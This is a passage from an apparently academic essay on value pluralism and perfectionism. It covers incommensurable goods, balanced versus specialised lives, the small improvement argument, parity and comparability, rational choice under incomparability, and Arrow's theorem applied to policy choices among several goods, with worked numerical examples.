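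These views explain why one person should live differently from another. But each person might still have exactly one best life, which she could miss by choosing the wrong career. Finnis and Raz go further by appealing to incommensurable goods. If reason can't rank two lives open to the same person, she can choose either without making a mistake.

Finnis thinks that none of his seven basic goods is more fundamental than the rest. Each can seem the most important when someone concentrates on it. A scholar may feel this way about knowledge, but if she were drowning she would feel it about life. She may reasonably organise her life around knowledge because of her temperament, training or opportunities, as long as she doesn't treat the other goods as worthless. For example, she can reasonably never find time for music, but it would be unreasonable for her to think music is a waste of everybody's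 time.

Raz starts from virtues that nobody can fully combine. For example, a contemplative nun's silence and detachment are hard to develop while raising four children, which calls for a different virtue, constant attention to particular people. Raz thinks that many such ways of life are good and that there is no rational ranking of them all. He also thinks that an autonomous person needs a range of worthwhile options, so the state has a reason to keep many of them available.

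This kind of pluralism implies that both women may be living well, but also that either is wrong if she thinks hers is the highest form of human life. Many religious believers think that about their own way of life, so this pluralism is less accommodating than it first appears.

### Balance and concentration

Andreas's doubt is about how to combine goods within one life. Hurka took up this question in *The Well-Rounded Life* (1987), using indifference curves from economics. Each curve joins combinations of goods that have equal value, and its shape shows how much of one good makes up for a loss of another.

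Suppose one life contains 5 units of achievement and 5 of knowledge, written (5,5), and another contains 9 and 1. Which life is better depends on how the amounts combine.

| Value of a life | (5,5) | (9,1) | Better life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the amounts | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Product of the amounts | 25 | 9 | The balanced one |
| Sum of the squares | 50 | 82 | The concentrated one |

With the sum, a unit of either good is always worth the same. With the product, a unit is worth more when it adds to the good a person has less of. Someone at (9,1) would gain 1 point from another unit of achievement and 9 points from another unit of knowledge. The squares reverse this, and she would gain 19 points from achievement and only 3 from knowledge. The squares might suit someone who thinks that the greatest accomplishments are worth far more than a collection of decent ones.

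Hurka argues for a balance among goods, other things being equal. In *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good* (2019), he says that a good has greater relative value when a person has had less of it than of the others. This supports Andreas's suspicion that after several decades of making guitars, making a few more added less to his life than something new would have.

One objection is that this recommends the life of a dilettante, who does a little of everything and none of it well. Hurka replies that the best life depends on which lives people can actually lead. Becoming good at anything takes years, so dividing time equally limits how good someone can become at each activity. If Andreas had split his time evenly, he might never have learned to build a fine guitar, and might have ended up at (4,4). Giving most of his time to guitars and some to reading might have got him to (8,3). Multiplying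 the two scores gives 16 for the even split, 24 for the mostly guitar-making life, and only 9 for his actual life, at (9,1). Hurka concludes that the best life for most people involves moderate specialisation.

People can also seek balance over time. *Prudential Perfectionism* reports two suggestions by the philosopher Antti Kauppinen. The first is that each human excellence should have a "star turn" in a life and a supporting role at other times. The second is that different excellences matter most at different ages, so hard work belongs to the prime of life and relaxation to old age. On either view, Andreas could have devoted his thirties to making guitars without living badly, but he should probably have spent less time on them later.

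All of these calculations need a common scale, and the choice of units can change the result. If we measure knowledge in units half the size, the same two lives become (5,10) and (9,2). The sums, previously tied, are now 15 and 11. The squares now favour the balanced life by 125 to 85, and the product still favours it, by 50 to 18. Adding up the goods therefore assumes an exchange rate between achievement and knowledge, so it isn't a neutral starting point. Finnis would deny that there is a correct rate. He could still think that a well-rounded life is often wise, but he couldn't prove it with a formula.

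### What a disjunction explains

A disjunctive account may look like a way of avoiding explanation. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that good things have any interesting property in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, she thought that calling something good always means that it is good in some way, and that a good fountain pen and a good logic book are good in different ways. The two could be said to share the property of being good in one way or another, but Thomson thought this could not be an interesting property because the ways themselves differ.

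Her doubt applies most directly to disjunctions of grounds. If a railway gives discounts to anyone who is a student or over sixty-five, a passenger who asks why her ticket was cheap learns more from "you're a student" than from "you're a student or over sixty-five". Similarly, Bertie's afternoon was good because he enjoyed it, and saying that it was either enjoyable or a development of his nature adds nothing. If the railway gave both discounts to help people on low incomes, that purpose would explain the whole policy. A perfectionist who replaces a list of goods with a list of grounds needs a similar common purpose if she wants to explain why these grounds and no others make things good.

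Thomson was a pluralist herself, so her argument is no reason to prefer a single ground. G. E. Moore, whom she was criticising, held that many different things are good but that they all share one simple property of goodness. This would let him compare them by how much goodness they have. But he thought nobody could analyse the property, so it doesn't help to explain why friendship is good.

Disjunctive accounts of lives are in a better position. A school might let pupils graduate if they do well in any four of six subjects. The rule doesn't need to explain why French or chemistry is worth learning, because the value of the subjects explains the rule. Similarly, if achievement and friendship are each good, we can understand why enough of both could make a life good. The perfectionist still needs a reason for drawing the line at two goods instead of one or three, and any exact line will be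 somewhat arbitrary.

Gilabert discusses the objection that his list of valuable capacities is just another "unconnected heap". He replies that the list excludes worthless capacities, and that it adds an explanation by tracing the value of an activity to the capacities it engages. He also proposes a single test for any life, whether the person develops and exercises her own valuable capacities in "an appropriate overall schedule". The second reply has some force because it explains why the same activity can be good for one person and not for another. The test gives the theory some unity, but it is less helpful because most of the difficult questions, including the one Andreas is asking, are about which schedule is appropriate.

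### Does pluralism still exclude worthless lives?

The grass-counter has had forty years of pleasure. A pluralist who counts pleasure as one of several goods and simply adds them up may have to accept that enough pleasure could make her life one of the best possible. Hurka raises this problem in general terms and thinks balancing helps. When someone has had a great deal of pleasure and very little knowledge, a little more knowledge improves her life more than a lot more pleasure. But he admits an immense amount of pleasure could still, in theory, be enough by itself. If the value of a life were the sum of the square roots of its goods, 5 units each of pleasure and knowledge would be better than 9 of pleasure and 1 of knowledge, but 20 units of pleasure alone would be exactly as good as 5 of each.

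Derek Parfit suggested a stricter view, on which pleasure and goods such as knowledge have little or no value separately. A person's good consists in knowing things, loving people or appreciating beauty while strongly wanting to do so. Hurka points out that the attitude has to be directed at the good itself. A man who reads poetry without interest while enjoying a bar of chocolate has both elements, but not the combination Parfit had in mind. Enjoying counting grass doesn't produce that combination either, because counting grass is trivial.

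Parfit's suggestion excludes the grass-counter, but it also leaves Bertie's afternoon with little or no value. It might also undervalue Andreas's work, if he was too worried to care much about the guitars as he built them. Hooker rejects the requirement to combine goods. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, he argues that pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy can each benefit a person without the others.

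A disjunctive account of lives can agree with Hooker about the separate goods and still exclude the grass-counter's life. Her pleasure is good for her, but no combination on the list consists of pleasure alone. Incommensurability doesn't justify including her life either, because a life with less of every good than the nun's and the mother's is worse than both, even if we cannot rationally rank those two against each other.

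A pluralist therefore doesn't have to accept every life as good, but pluralism alone doesn't identify the worthless ones. That depends on which combinations of goods are on the list. If a perfectionist adds a new combination whenever she meets a contented person with an odd way of life, she will eventually exclude nobody and will have given up the claim that some lives are poor even when people embrace them.

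### Wall's restricted neutrality principle

Pluralism also gives perfectionists a limited reason to want a neutral state. In 2010 the philosopher Steven Wall proposed a restricted neutrality principle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. It covers two or more ideals of the good that meet three conditions:

1. The ideals are eligible for people who live in a particular political society.
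2. They have adherents in that society.
3. Reason cannot rank them as better or worse than one another.

To the extent that the state aims to promote the good in that society, its support should be neutral between these ideals. If contemplative life and family life both meet the conditions, a government must not subsidise families on the ground that family life is superior. It may still favour both over a life of counting blades of grass. The principle is therefore consistent with Raz's claim that the state may act against "worthless and demeaning" conceptions of the good.

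The principle would settle some disputes. Under it, a perfectionist government that already thinks several religions, arts and careers are worthwhile should not favour one of them. This would partly reassure citizens who fear that perfectionism means an official way of life.

Most disputes, however, are about whether the third condition holds. A Catholic who believes that contemplation is the highest human activity will say that reason can rank it above family life, and a secular critic of convents will say that reason can rank it below. Before applying the principle, the state has to decide that both are wrong, which is a contested judgement about the good. Officials may also be unable to tell whether two ideals are unrankable or whether nobody has yet found the argument for ranking them. They could stay neutral whenever competent people disagree, but that would bring them close to the broader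 neutrality that perfectionists reject.

The second condition causes a different problem, because governments influence which ideals have adherents. If a state lets a traditional craft die out, it no longer has to give it equal support. Even where all three conditions clearly hold, people may disagree about what equal support is. A convent needs little more than quiet, while an opera company needs a building, an orchestra and a large audience. Equal funding would leave the opera company without an orchestra, while funding each according to its needs would give the opera company nearly all the money.

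## Can a choice between incommensurable goods be rational?

Wall's principle applies only where reason cannot rank two ways of life, and a sceptic may doubt that such cases exist. Raz argues against the sceptic, starting with someone who could have a successful career as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. That could be because they are equally good, so Raz tries to rule this out by imagining a slight improvement to one of them.

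### The small improvement argument

The philosopher Ruth Chang, who gave the argument its name, suggests a pay rise of ten dollars. Applied to the legal career, the argument runs:

1. Law is neither better nor worse than music.
2. Law with ten dollars more is better than law.
3. Law with ten dollars more is not better than music.
4. So law and music are not equally good either.

If a career in law and a career in music were equally good, adding ten dollars to law would make it the better choice, because whatever is better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. But hardly anyone torn between the two would find that ten dollars settled the matter, so the careers are not equally good.

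Premise 2 holds as long as money is worth having. Premise 1 is plausible because each career is better in some ways, and nothing seems to determine how much of one advantage makes up for the lack of another. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) observe in *The case for comparability* that whatever makes premise 1 plausible lends similar support to premise 3, because ten dollars barely changes the comparison.

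### Do people accept the premises?

Philosophers usually defend the premises by appealing to readers' intuitions. Messerli and Reuter (2016), in *Hard cases of comparison*, asked 99 people recruited through Mechanical Turk to compare successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist. Forty-two said that neither was better, and 33 of them still said this when the legal career came with two additional holidays. Another 97 people compared careers at two similar law firms in New York. Nearly all of them at first judged neither firm better, but when one firm offered the extra holidays, 85% of this group thought it was better.

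So people treat the two kinds of choice differently. Messerli and Reuter then asked whether law with the holidays was better than law without them, and 20 of the 33 said yes, thereby accepting all three premises. Those 20 were only about a fifth of the people who compared law with art, but the argument requires just one case in which the premises are true. Someone who clearly prefers law to art isn't a counterexample.

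Messerli and Reuter say that these 20 people violated transitivity. This is a little misleading, because these people's answers are consistent with "better than" being transitive. In their answers, "neither better nor worse than" is not transitive, and on Raz's view it shouldn't be.

Oddly, 13 of the 33 people saw no improvement in two free holidays. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, found that such answers were more common when less was at stake. Participants named two drinks, two events or two university courses that they couldn't rank, and then learned that one came with a 5% discount. Among those who still couldn't rank them, 17 of 29 said that the discounted course was better than the same course at full price. Only 6 of 21 said this about drinks, and 3 of 14 about events. But when 103 other people considered the discount on its own, at least 85%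 preferred it in every case. People who have just treated a discount as too small to matter probably want to be consistent, so they ignore it again. If so, their answers are not much evidence against premise 2.

### A model with many weightings

The premises could all be true if several weights are equally defensible, as in the earlier comparison of law with philosophy. Suppose the careers differ only in their amounts of understanding and beauty. Law has 8 units of understanding and 2 of beauty, written (8,2), and music has (2,8). Improved law, which has more interesting cases, has (9,2). A career's score is *w* times its understanding plus (1 − *w*) times its beauty. The defensible, or admissible, values of *w* run from 0.4 to 0.6, and as before, one career is better than another only if it scores higher at all of them.

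| Career | *w* = 0.4 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (8,2) | 4.4 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Music (2,8) | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Improved law (9,2) | 4.8 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Improved law scores higher than law at every weight, so it is better than law. It scores higher than music only when *w* is above about 0.46, so it is not better than music. Law and music each score higher at some weights, so neither is better, and they can't be equally good because their scores differ at nearly every weight.

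A large enough improvement does settle the choice. A legal career with (12,2) would score 6.0 at a weight of 0.4, and its lead over music would be larger at every other admissible weight. This seems right, since someone torn between two careers might not hesitate if one became much more attractive.

The model also rules out some choices. A career with (10,0) is undominated, because every alternative with more beauty has less understanding. But it scores 4.0, 5.0 and 6.0 at the three weights in the table, less than improved law at each, so choosing it over improved law would be a mistake. So even if goods are incommensurable, some ways of trading one for another are bad.

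The model doesn't explain why 0.4 is admissible and 0.39 is not. It also doesn't settle what it means for one career to rank above another at some weights and below it at others, a question philosophers have answered very differently.

### Ignorance

Perhaps only one weight is correct and nobody knows which. If so, either one career is better than the other or they are exactly equal, and people who accept premises 1 and 3 are confusing "not better" with "not known to be better".

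Messerli and Reuter doubt this. In another of their studies, people compared going out with friends once a week with doing sports once a week, and most people know what both are like. Of the participants who ranked neither higher, 60% still ranked neither higher when going out with friends came with an extra dollar. Messerli and Reuter argue that if the options had merely been too close to tell apart, the dollar should have changed more people's answers. But that depends on how uncertain people were. Someone who compares two big jars of coins by eye, and could be wrong by a hundred coins, still won't know which jar holds more after one coin is added to one of them.

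A more serious difficulty is saying what the missing knowledge would be. Anyone can empty the jars and count, but a person who had lived both careers to the end might still be unable to rank them. Derek Parfit, discussing a similar case of two poets and a novelist competing for a prize, thought the imprecision was "part of what we would know if we knew the full facts".

### Vagueness

John Broome thinks that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. On this reading, each admissible weight in the model is one acceptable way of making "better" precise. It is neither true nor false that law is better than music. But at every weight, either law is better, music is better, or they are equal, so it is true that one of the three relations holds, even though it is indeterminate which. Premise 1, that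 neither career is better, is therefore not true on this reading.

Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. A series of legal careers, each slightly better than the last, could run from clearly worse than music to clearly better. If there is a middle stretch in which law is neither better nor worse, its upper edge is surely blurred. For a career on that edge, it is false that music is better than the career, but not false that the career is better than music. Broome's "collapsing principle" is that if it is false that *y* is better than *x*, and not false that *x* is better than *y*, then *x* is better than *y*. So the career on the edge is better than music and was never a borderline case. The middle stretch would need a perfectly sharp edge, which is hard to believe, so Broome concludes that there is only vagueness.

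The collapsing principle is meant to hold for comparatives in general, but Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample about weight. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not determinately false that the statue is heavier. The principle therefore implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The same reasoning implies that the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. Both conclusions could be true only if part of the crown belonged to the statue and part of it didn't, and nothing in the case suggests that.

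Several philosophers have tried to repair the principle, but these repairs are also controversial. Without the principle, vagueness is still a good explanation of hard comparisons, and a simple one, since everyone already accepts that many words are vague. But Broome has not shown that vagueness is the only explanation.

### Incomparability

Raz himself thinks that the careers in law and music are incomparable. In his view, it is plainly false that either is better or that they are equally good, and no other positive relation holds between them.

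Raz supports the possibility of incomparability with a different kind of example. Someone offers a woman a large sum of money to leave her husband for a month, and she is indignant. Raz thinks that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. He doesn't explain her indignation by saying that companionship is worth more than the money, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The example also doesn't help much with the choice between law and music, because someone can be a perfectly good clarinettist and still have compared the two careers.

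### Parity

Chang thinks the careers are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, traces the word "incommensurable" to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no ratio of whole numbers relates the side of a square to its diagonal. The diagonal is still longer than the side, so lacking a common unit in their sense doesn't prevent comparison.

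Chang's main argument for parity, the chaining argument, starts with a comparison of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they worked in such different fields that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Since Mozart is better than the last sculptor, the two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small difference in a single respect can't turn comparable things into incomparable ones. So the second-last sculptor is also comparable with Mozart, and so on back to Michelangelo.

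The argument resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, locates the weak point at the step in the series from a sculptor who is clearly worse than Mozart to one who isn't. Anyone who believes in only three relations will say that comparability ends there, and has no reason to accept Chang's claim about small differences at that step.

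Carlson also finds Chang's description of parity obscure. She compares it to distance, because London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart and this fact favours neither city. But distance isn't something that one city can have more of than another, whereas value is supposed to be something that careers and artists have more or less of. Carlson suggests a definition that uses only the word "better". Roughly, two things that are neither better nor worse than each other are on a par if some third thing is better than one of them and on the very edge of being better than the other. (He adds parallel conditions for things that are worse.)

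By this definition, law and music are on a par in the many-weightings model. A legal career with scores of (11,2) is better than law. It ties with music at a weight of 0.4 and beats it at every other weight in the model, so any career better than this one would also be better than music. On this account, parity seems less mysterious but also less like a new discovery, since Raz could accept the whole pattern and still call the careers incomparable.

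Messerli and Reuter ran an experiment to try to decide between incomparability and theories such as Chang's. They found 71 people who ranked a career as a lawyer neither above nor below one as an architect, and asked how many additional holidays would persuade them to choose one of the two. The average was about nine days. If the careers are incomparable, they reasoned, people who accept the offer are really choosing the holidays, so those who care most about holidays should need the fewest. They found almost no correlation (−0.07) and took this as evidence that people can roughly compare the careers. But on Chang's view, too, a free day should improve a career more for someone who loves holidays. The result is therefore puzzling on either view, and may only show that people's ratings of how much they care about holidays are a poor measure.

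### Permissible preferences

In Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity, one thing is better than another if reason requires people to prefer it, two things are equally good if reason requires indifference, and they are on a par if reason permits preferring either. This fits the model well, because someone who uses a weight of 0.4 prefers music to law, someone who uses 0.6 prefers law, and neither is making a mistake, but nobody may prefer law to improved law. Rabinowicz counts fifteen possible value relations that combine such requirements and permissions, although he allows that some may never occur.

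Dorr and colleagues point out an awkward consequence of Rabinowicz's account. Suppose people can rationally prefer law to music or be indifferent, but cannot rationally prefer music. Everyone must then rank law at least as high as music, so on his account law is at least as good as music, and music is not at least as good as law. That would ordinarily mean law is better, but Rabinowicz has to deny this because nobody is required to prefer it. He seems willing to accept the result.

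### The case for full comparability

Dorr and colleagues think there are no cases in which a fourth relation holds instead of "better", "worse" or "equally good". They defend Comparability, the principle that if two things can be assessed for how good they are at all, one is at least as good as the other. They think the same is true of "healthy", "beautiful" and every other word with a comparative form.

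Their evidence comes from inferences that people make without hesitation, such as concluding that Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's because Taylor's isn't as good as Kyle's. But if the papers could be incomparable, Taylor's might not be as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better. People don't draw this kind of inference from "not" with other relations. For example, nobody concludes that a computer is part of a carburettor because the carburettor isn't part of the computer.

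Another argument starts from the inference that if Kara is healthy and Sam is not, Kara is healthier than Sam. By the same reasoning, a good career is always better than one that isn't good. Suppose a clarinettist's possible careers form a ladder, differing only in salary, by ten dollars a step, from a miserable wage to a comfortable one. Somewhere on the ladder, a good career comes just above one that isn't good. If Raz is right about his original example, there should be a legal career that is incomparable with both. But if that legal career is good, it is better than the lower clarinet career, and if it isn't good, it is worse than the upper one.

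Raz could say that there is no incomparability at that one step. But the same argument applies to the steps from good to very good careers and from very good careers to the very best, so he would need many such exceptions. He does better to reject the inference about Kara and Sam. Perhaps people who call Sam "not healthy" usually mean that he falls well short of health, in which case the inference is safe. Dorr and colleagues consider a similar reply to their example about the papers and find that the two cases differ. It makes sense to say that Cassidy isn't happy but isn't unhappy either, whereas it sounds contradictory to say that Cassidy is no less happy than Riley, but not at least as happy.

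This is a strong case about the meaning of "better", and Raz can't easily avoid it by talking about reasons instead, because "more reason" is also a comparative. Dorr and colleagues think the supposed counterexamples are borderline cases, so their view is close to Broome's but doesn't rely on his principle. In a companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl accept some surprising consequences, including that there is almost always one thing a person ought to do.

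That wouldn't help the person choosing between law and music much. If it is indeterminate which career is better, she can't find out by thinking harder, but she still has to choose.

### Best, or not worse than any other

The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two rules for choosing. An optimiser chooses an option that is at least as good as every alternative, while a maximiser, in Sen's sense, chooses one that is not worse than any alternative. The rules agree when every pair of options can be ranked, but they differ in the model. If the options are law, music and improved law, no option is at least as good as all the others, so an optimiser has nothing she may choose. A maximiser may choose music or improved law, but not law, because improved law is better.

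Maximising seems the more sensible rule. As Raz argues, someone who takes up music for its beauty has acted for a good reason, and equally respectable reasons for choosing law don't make that reason any worse. Chang disagrees where options are truly incomparable. She holds that a choice is justified only by a positive relation between the options, so a person could justify choosing either career if the two were on a par, but not if they were incomparable. But a person who learns that the careers are on a par knows no more about which to choose than one who learns that they are incomparable, so it is hard to see why only the first could choose rationally.

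According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers reject both rules and think a person may choose an option that is good enough even when a better one is available. They would let her take the original legal career and turn down the improved one, perhaps because there is something admirable in not always wanting more.

### Choosing again and again

Maximising can go wrong over time. Suppose a woman has the improved legal career (9,2). She may swap it for music (2,8), because music isn't worse. Later she may swap music for the original legal career (8,2), because that isn't worse than music either. She now has a worse career than she started with, although the rule allowed both swaps. If somebody then offers to restore the improved career for a small fee, it seems reasonable to pay, and the process can begin again.

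Nien-hê Hsieh replies that someone who keeps switching has misunderstood what makes careers worth choosing. A career goes well only if a person sticks with it, and constant switching is close to having no career. People also tend to value what they have chosen more over time. After five years in an orchestra, someone who chose music over law may care more about the beauty of music than she did at first, and law may no longer be an equally reasonable choice for her.

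This is true of careers and marriages, but Broome doubts that choosing always adds value in this way. Someone who swaps one painting for another has no time to grow into her choice if she swaps again the same afternoon. Broome's own reply is that someone who chooses music over improved law also decides against every legal career worse than improved law, so she has already turned down the original legal career when it comes up. She may change her mind, but then she has to disown her earlier choice. Broome doesn't think it irrational to end up worse off that way, but it is puzzling for someone to endorse both swaps at once.

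The model helps to show why. The first swap looks good only at weights below about 0.46, and the second only at weights above 0.5, so no single view of how understanding compares with beauty supports both. A drawback of Broome's reply is that whether she may now take the legal career depends on what she once gave up, whereas a stranger with the same two options could take it freely.

Chang thinks the chooser can create a reason to stick with the option she chose. Some reasons are "given" because they come from facts about the options. When these don't settle the choice, as happens when options are on a par, she can create a new, "will-based" reason for one option by committing herself to it. Promises also create reasons that didn't exist before, so the idea that people can make reasons by willing them is less suspicious than it may seem. But Chang's account doesn't explain why a person who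 created a reason this morning can't cancel it this afternoon.

For Chang, commitment is also why a coin toss is the wrong way to settle a hard choice. Reuter and Messerli found that many people disagree. Among participants who still couldn't rank two university courses after the discount, 15 out of 29 thought a coin toss appropriate, about the same proportion as among those whom the discount had swayed (14 out of 25). The stakes mattered more. When people chose between two foreign countries to live in, 75% accepted a coin toss for a stay of one year, but only 50% for a stay of 25 years. Chang's claim is about how people should choose, so a survey can't refute it. But the result suggests that people want to commit when a choice is important, whether or not the options are hard to compare.

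### A small bonus on an uncertain prize

Even a single choice can pose a problem if chance is involved. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) describes a case like this. Someone must choose between two gambles before a fair coin lands and decides which career she gets. One of the gambles comes with a bonus of one unit of understanding.

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Without the bonus | Law (8,2) | Music (2,8) |
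| With the bonus | Improved music (3,8) | Improved law (9,2) |

Taking the bonus seems obviously right, because both gambles give her an even chance of each career and one adds something good whichever career she gets. But if the coin lands heads, improved music is not better than law, since law scores higher at a weight of 0.6. If it lands tails, improved law is not better than music. She knows in advance that the bonus gamble won't give her a better result than the other gamble would have, so it is hard to see why she must choose it.

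In the model, her average score without the bonus is 5.0 at every weight. With the bonus it is 5.4, 5.5 and 5.6 at weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. So if she compares the gambles as wholes, the bonus gamble is better at every weight. To justify turning it down, she would have to use a high weight if the coin lands heads, so that law scores higher, and a low weight if it lands tails, so that music scores higher. The relative value of understanding and beauty would then depend on a coin toss, which would be strange.

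Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, also argue for taking the bonus. They first answer the objection that someone who knew how the coin had landed would not prefer the bonus gamble, and that it seems reasonable to defer to a better-informed version of oneself. Suppose instead that she will be a lawyer in any case, and can choose only whether to receive a bonus on heads or on tails. If she knew how the coin had landed, she would prefer the gamble that pays the bonus, but without knowing, she should be indifferent. So people can't always adopt the attitudes they would have if they knew more.

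Their positive argument doesn't need numerical weights. It adds a third outcome, such as prison, that is worse than both careers in every way. If a coin toss decides between law and prison, she shouldn't care which side gives her law, and the same goes for music and prison. The argument then uses four gambles over three equally likely events.

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
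| A | Law | Music | Prison |
| B | Prison | Music | Law |
| C | Music | Prison | Law |
| D | Music | Law | Prison |

Each gamble differs from the one above it only in that prison has changed places with a career. She should therefore be indifferent between A and B, B and C, and C and D, and so between A and D. A and D both give her prison in event 3, so that event can't affect how she ranks them. Setting it aside leaves an even chance of law or music, with the events reversed between A and D. So she shouldn't care whether heads brings law and tails music, or the other way round. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, the gamble with the bonus is better than the reversed version of the gamble without it, so she should take the bonus.

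Someone could resist the argument by denying that she should be indifferent between a coin toss that gives her law on heads and prison on tails and one that gives her the reverse. But law and prison are easy to rank, and anyone who rejected this step would have to give up most ordinary reasoning about chances.

Francis and Gustafsson add an example in which one job offers $160,000 a year and 35 days of holiday. Another offers an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. A person could reasonably prefer the first job to the gamble without preferring it to either of the packages she might win. Comparing final outcomes in pairs leaves out the money and free time she cares about.

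*Hard Choices Made Harder* uses Hare's case to show that no theory of rational choice can satisfy all of a handful of principles that each look plausible, so any rule will have some unwelcome consequence. Hare considered prospectism, a rule that allows a choice if it has the highest expected value on at least one coherent way of completing the chooser's preferences. *Ensemble prospectism* (2017) refines the rule by using the rankings that all such completions produce. In the model, prospectism allows any option that is best at one or more admissible weights. It requires her to take the bonus, and a person who keeps to one weight will never move from improved law to law through a series of swaps.

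But prospectism is strict about compromises. Suppose she could also choose a balanced career with (5,5), which scores 5.0 at every weight. It beats music at a weight of 0.6, where music scores 4.4, and improved law at 0.4, where improved law scores 4.8, so it is not worse than either. A maximiser choosing among the three careers may therefore take it. Prospectism forbids it, because at every weight either music or improved law scores higher. Maximising also forbids it if she can toss a coin between those two careers, since the toss averages 5.2, 5.25 and 5.3 at the three weights. It seems wrong to tell someone who wants some of both goods that she should gamble on getting mostly one. The fault is probably in the scoring, which adds up the goods and gives no credit for balance. If Hurka is right that a good is worth more to a person who has less of it, the balanced career deserves a higher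 score.

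## How can a policy aim at several incommensurable goods?

A government has to choose for other people, and it usually has to consider more than two goods. Suppose a town council can afford one new programme and wants it to promote knowledge, friendship and play. Officials score each of three proposals from 1 to 3 on each good.

| Programme | Knowledge | Friendship | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: evening classes | 3 | 2 | 1 |
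| B: neighbourhood club | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C: hands-on science museum | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Every programme is best on one good and worst on another, so the council can't rule any of them out as worse all round. It also can't settle the choice by asking which programme does better on most of the goods, because whichever it picks, another is better on two of the three. B beats A on friendship and play, C beats B on knowledge and play, and A beats C on knowledge and friendship.

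Asking the citizens may not help. If a third of them care only about knowledge, a third only about friendship and a third only about play, votes between pairs of programmes produce the same cycle. The outcome then depends on the order of the votes. If the council first puts A against B and then the winner against C, C wins. If it starts with B against C, A wins, and if it starts with A against C, B wins.

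### Arrow's theorem, with goods as the voters

A better voting rule would not solve the problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining the rankings of different voters, and it applies equally well to rankings by different goods. Suppose the council wants a rule that meets four conditions:

1. However the goods rank the programmes, the rule produces a complete overall ranking, possibly with ties but without cycles.
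2. A programme that is better on every good ranks higher overall.
3. The overall ranking of two programmes depends only on how each good ranks those two.
4. No single good settles every comparison by itself.

With three or more programmes, no rule meets all four. The proof is short for three goods if we also assume that the rule doesn't favour a programme because of its name and that no two programmes tie on any good.

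Suppose that when one programme is better on knowledge and its rival is better on the other two goods, as with A and B, the rule ranks the programme with more knowledge at least as high. Let programme Z be better than programme Y on all three goods, so Z ranks above Y. Let programme X be better than Z on knowledge but worse on friendship and play, so X ranks at least as high as Z. X must therefore rank above Y, even though X could be better or worse than Y on friendship and on play. So the programme with more knowledge always ranks higher, however the two compare on the other goods, which violates condition 4.

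The same reasoning applies to friendship and play. The only remaining possibility is that any two goods together outweigh the third, which is the rule that produced the cycle.

Someone who thinks the goods are incommensurable can reject condition 1, because she never expected a complete ranking. But rejecting it gives the council little guidance. Later versions of the theorem allow gaps in the ranking, but they imply that for some group of goods, a programme that is worse on any one of them cannot rank higher overall. If all three goods belong to that group, the council can never call a programme better when it is worse on even one good.

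The other way out is to use more information. Arrow's conditions let the rule use only the *order* of the programmes on each good. If the scores also measure how much better one programme is than another, and a point of knowledge can be compared with a point of friendship, the council can add the scores up. Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains even if each good has a scale that measures these differences, like a temperature scale, if the scales can't be compared with one another.

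The rules the council can use to combine scores depend on which comparisons it can make between goods. If it can compare *differences*, such as the step from 1 to 2 on knowledge with the same step on play, it can use weighted sums. If it can compare *levels*, it can choose the programme whose lowest score is highest. Multiplying the scores doesn't require an exchange rate between units, because halving the unit for one good doubles every programme's product and doesn't change the ranking. But it does require a true zero on every scale, and it's hard to say what zero friendship would be. It also treats doubling any one good as equally important as doubling any other, which is a contestable judgement about value.

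If a point of each good counts the same, A, B and C tie on all these rules. Each programme's scores add up to 6 and multiply to 6, and the lowest is 1. Any rule that treats the goods alike must give a tie, because each programme has one 3, one 2 and one 1. A small improvement, such as free biscuits at the neighbourhood club, would then be enough to break the tie, which is hard to believe if the goods are incommensurable.

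### Choosing weights

Councils usually break such ties by giving the goods different weights. The table lists the weights for knowledge, friendship and play in that order.

| Weights | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 2.30 | 1.80 | 1.90 | A |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1.90 | 2.30 | 1.80 | B |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.20 | C |
| 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 1.85 | A |
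| 0.33, 0.42, 0.25 | 2.08 | 2.09 | 1.83 | B |

The last two rows differ only slightly, but a different programme comes first in each. This is because, if the weights add up to 1, A scores higher than B exactly when the weight on knowledge is above one third. Likewise, B scores higher than C exactly when the weight on friendship is above one third, and C scores higher than A exactly when the weight on play is. In the fourth row, friendship has the largest weight, but the programme that does most for friendship does not come first.

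The officials therefore cannot set a weight just by judging that friendship matters more than knowledge. They also need to say what they mean by a point, because the choice of units affects the result.

The council could take its weights from a survey like the one by Benjamin and colleagues, but a perfectionist would treat the answers as indirect evidence at most.

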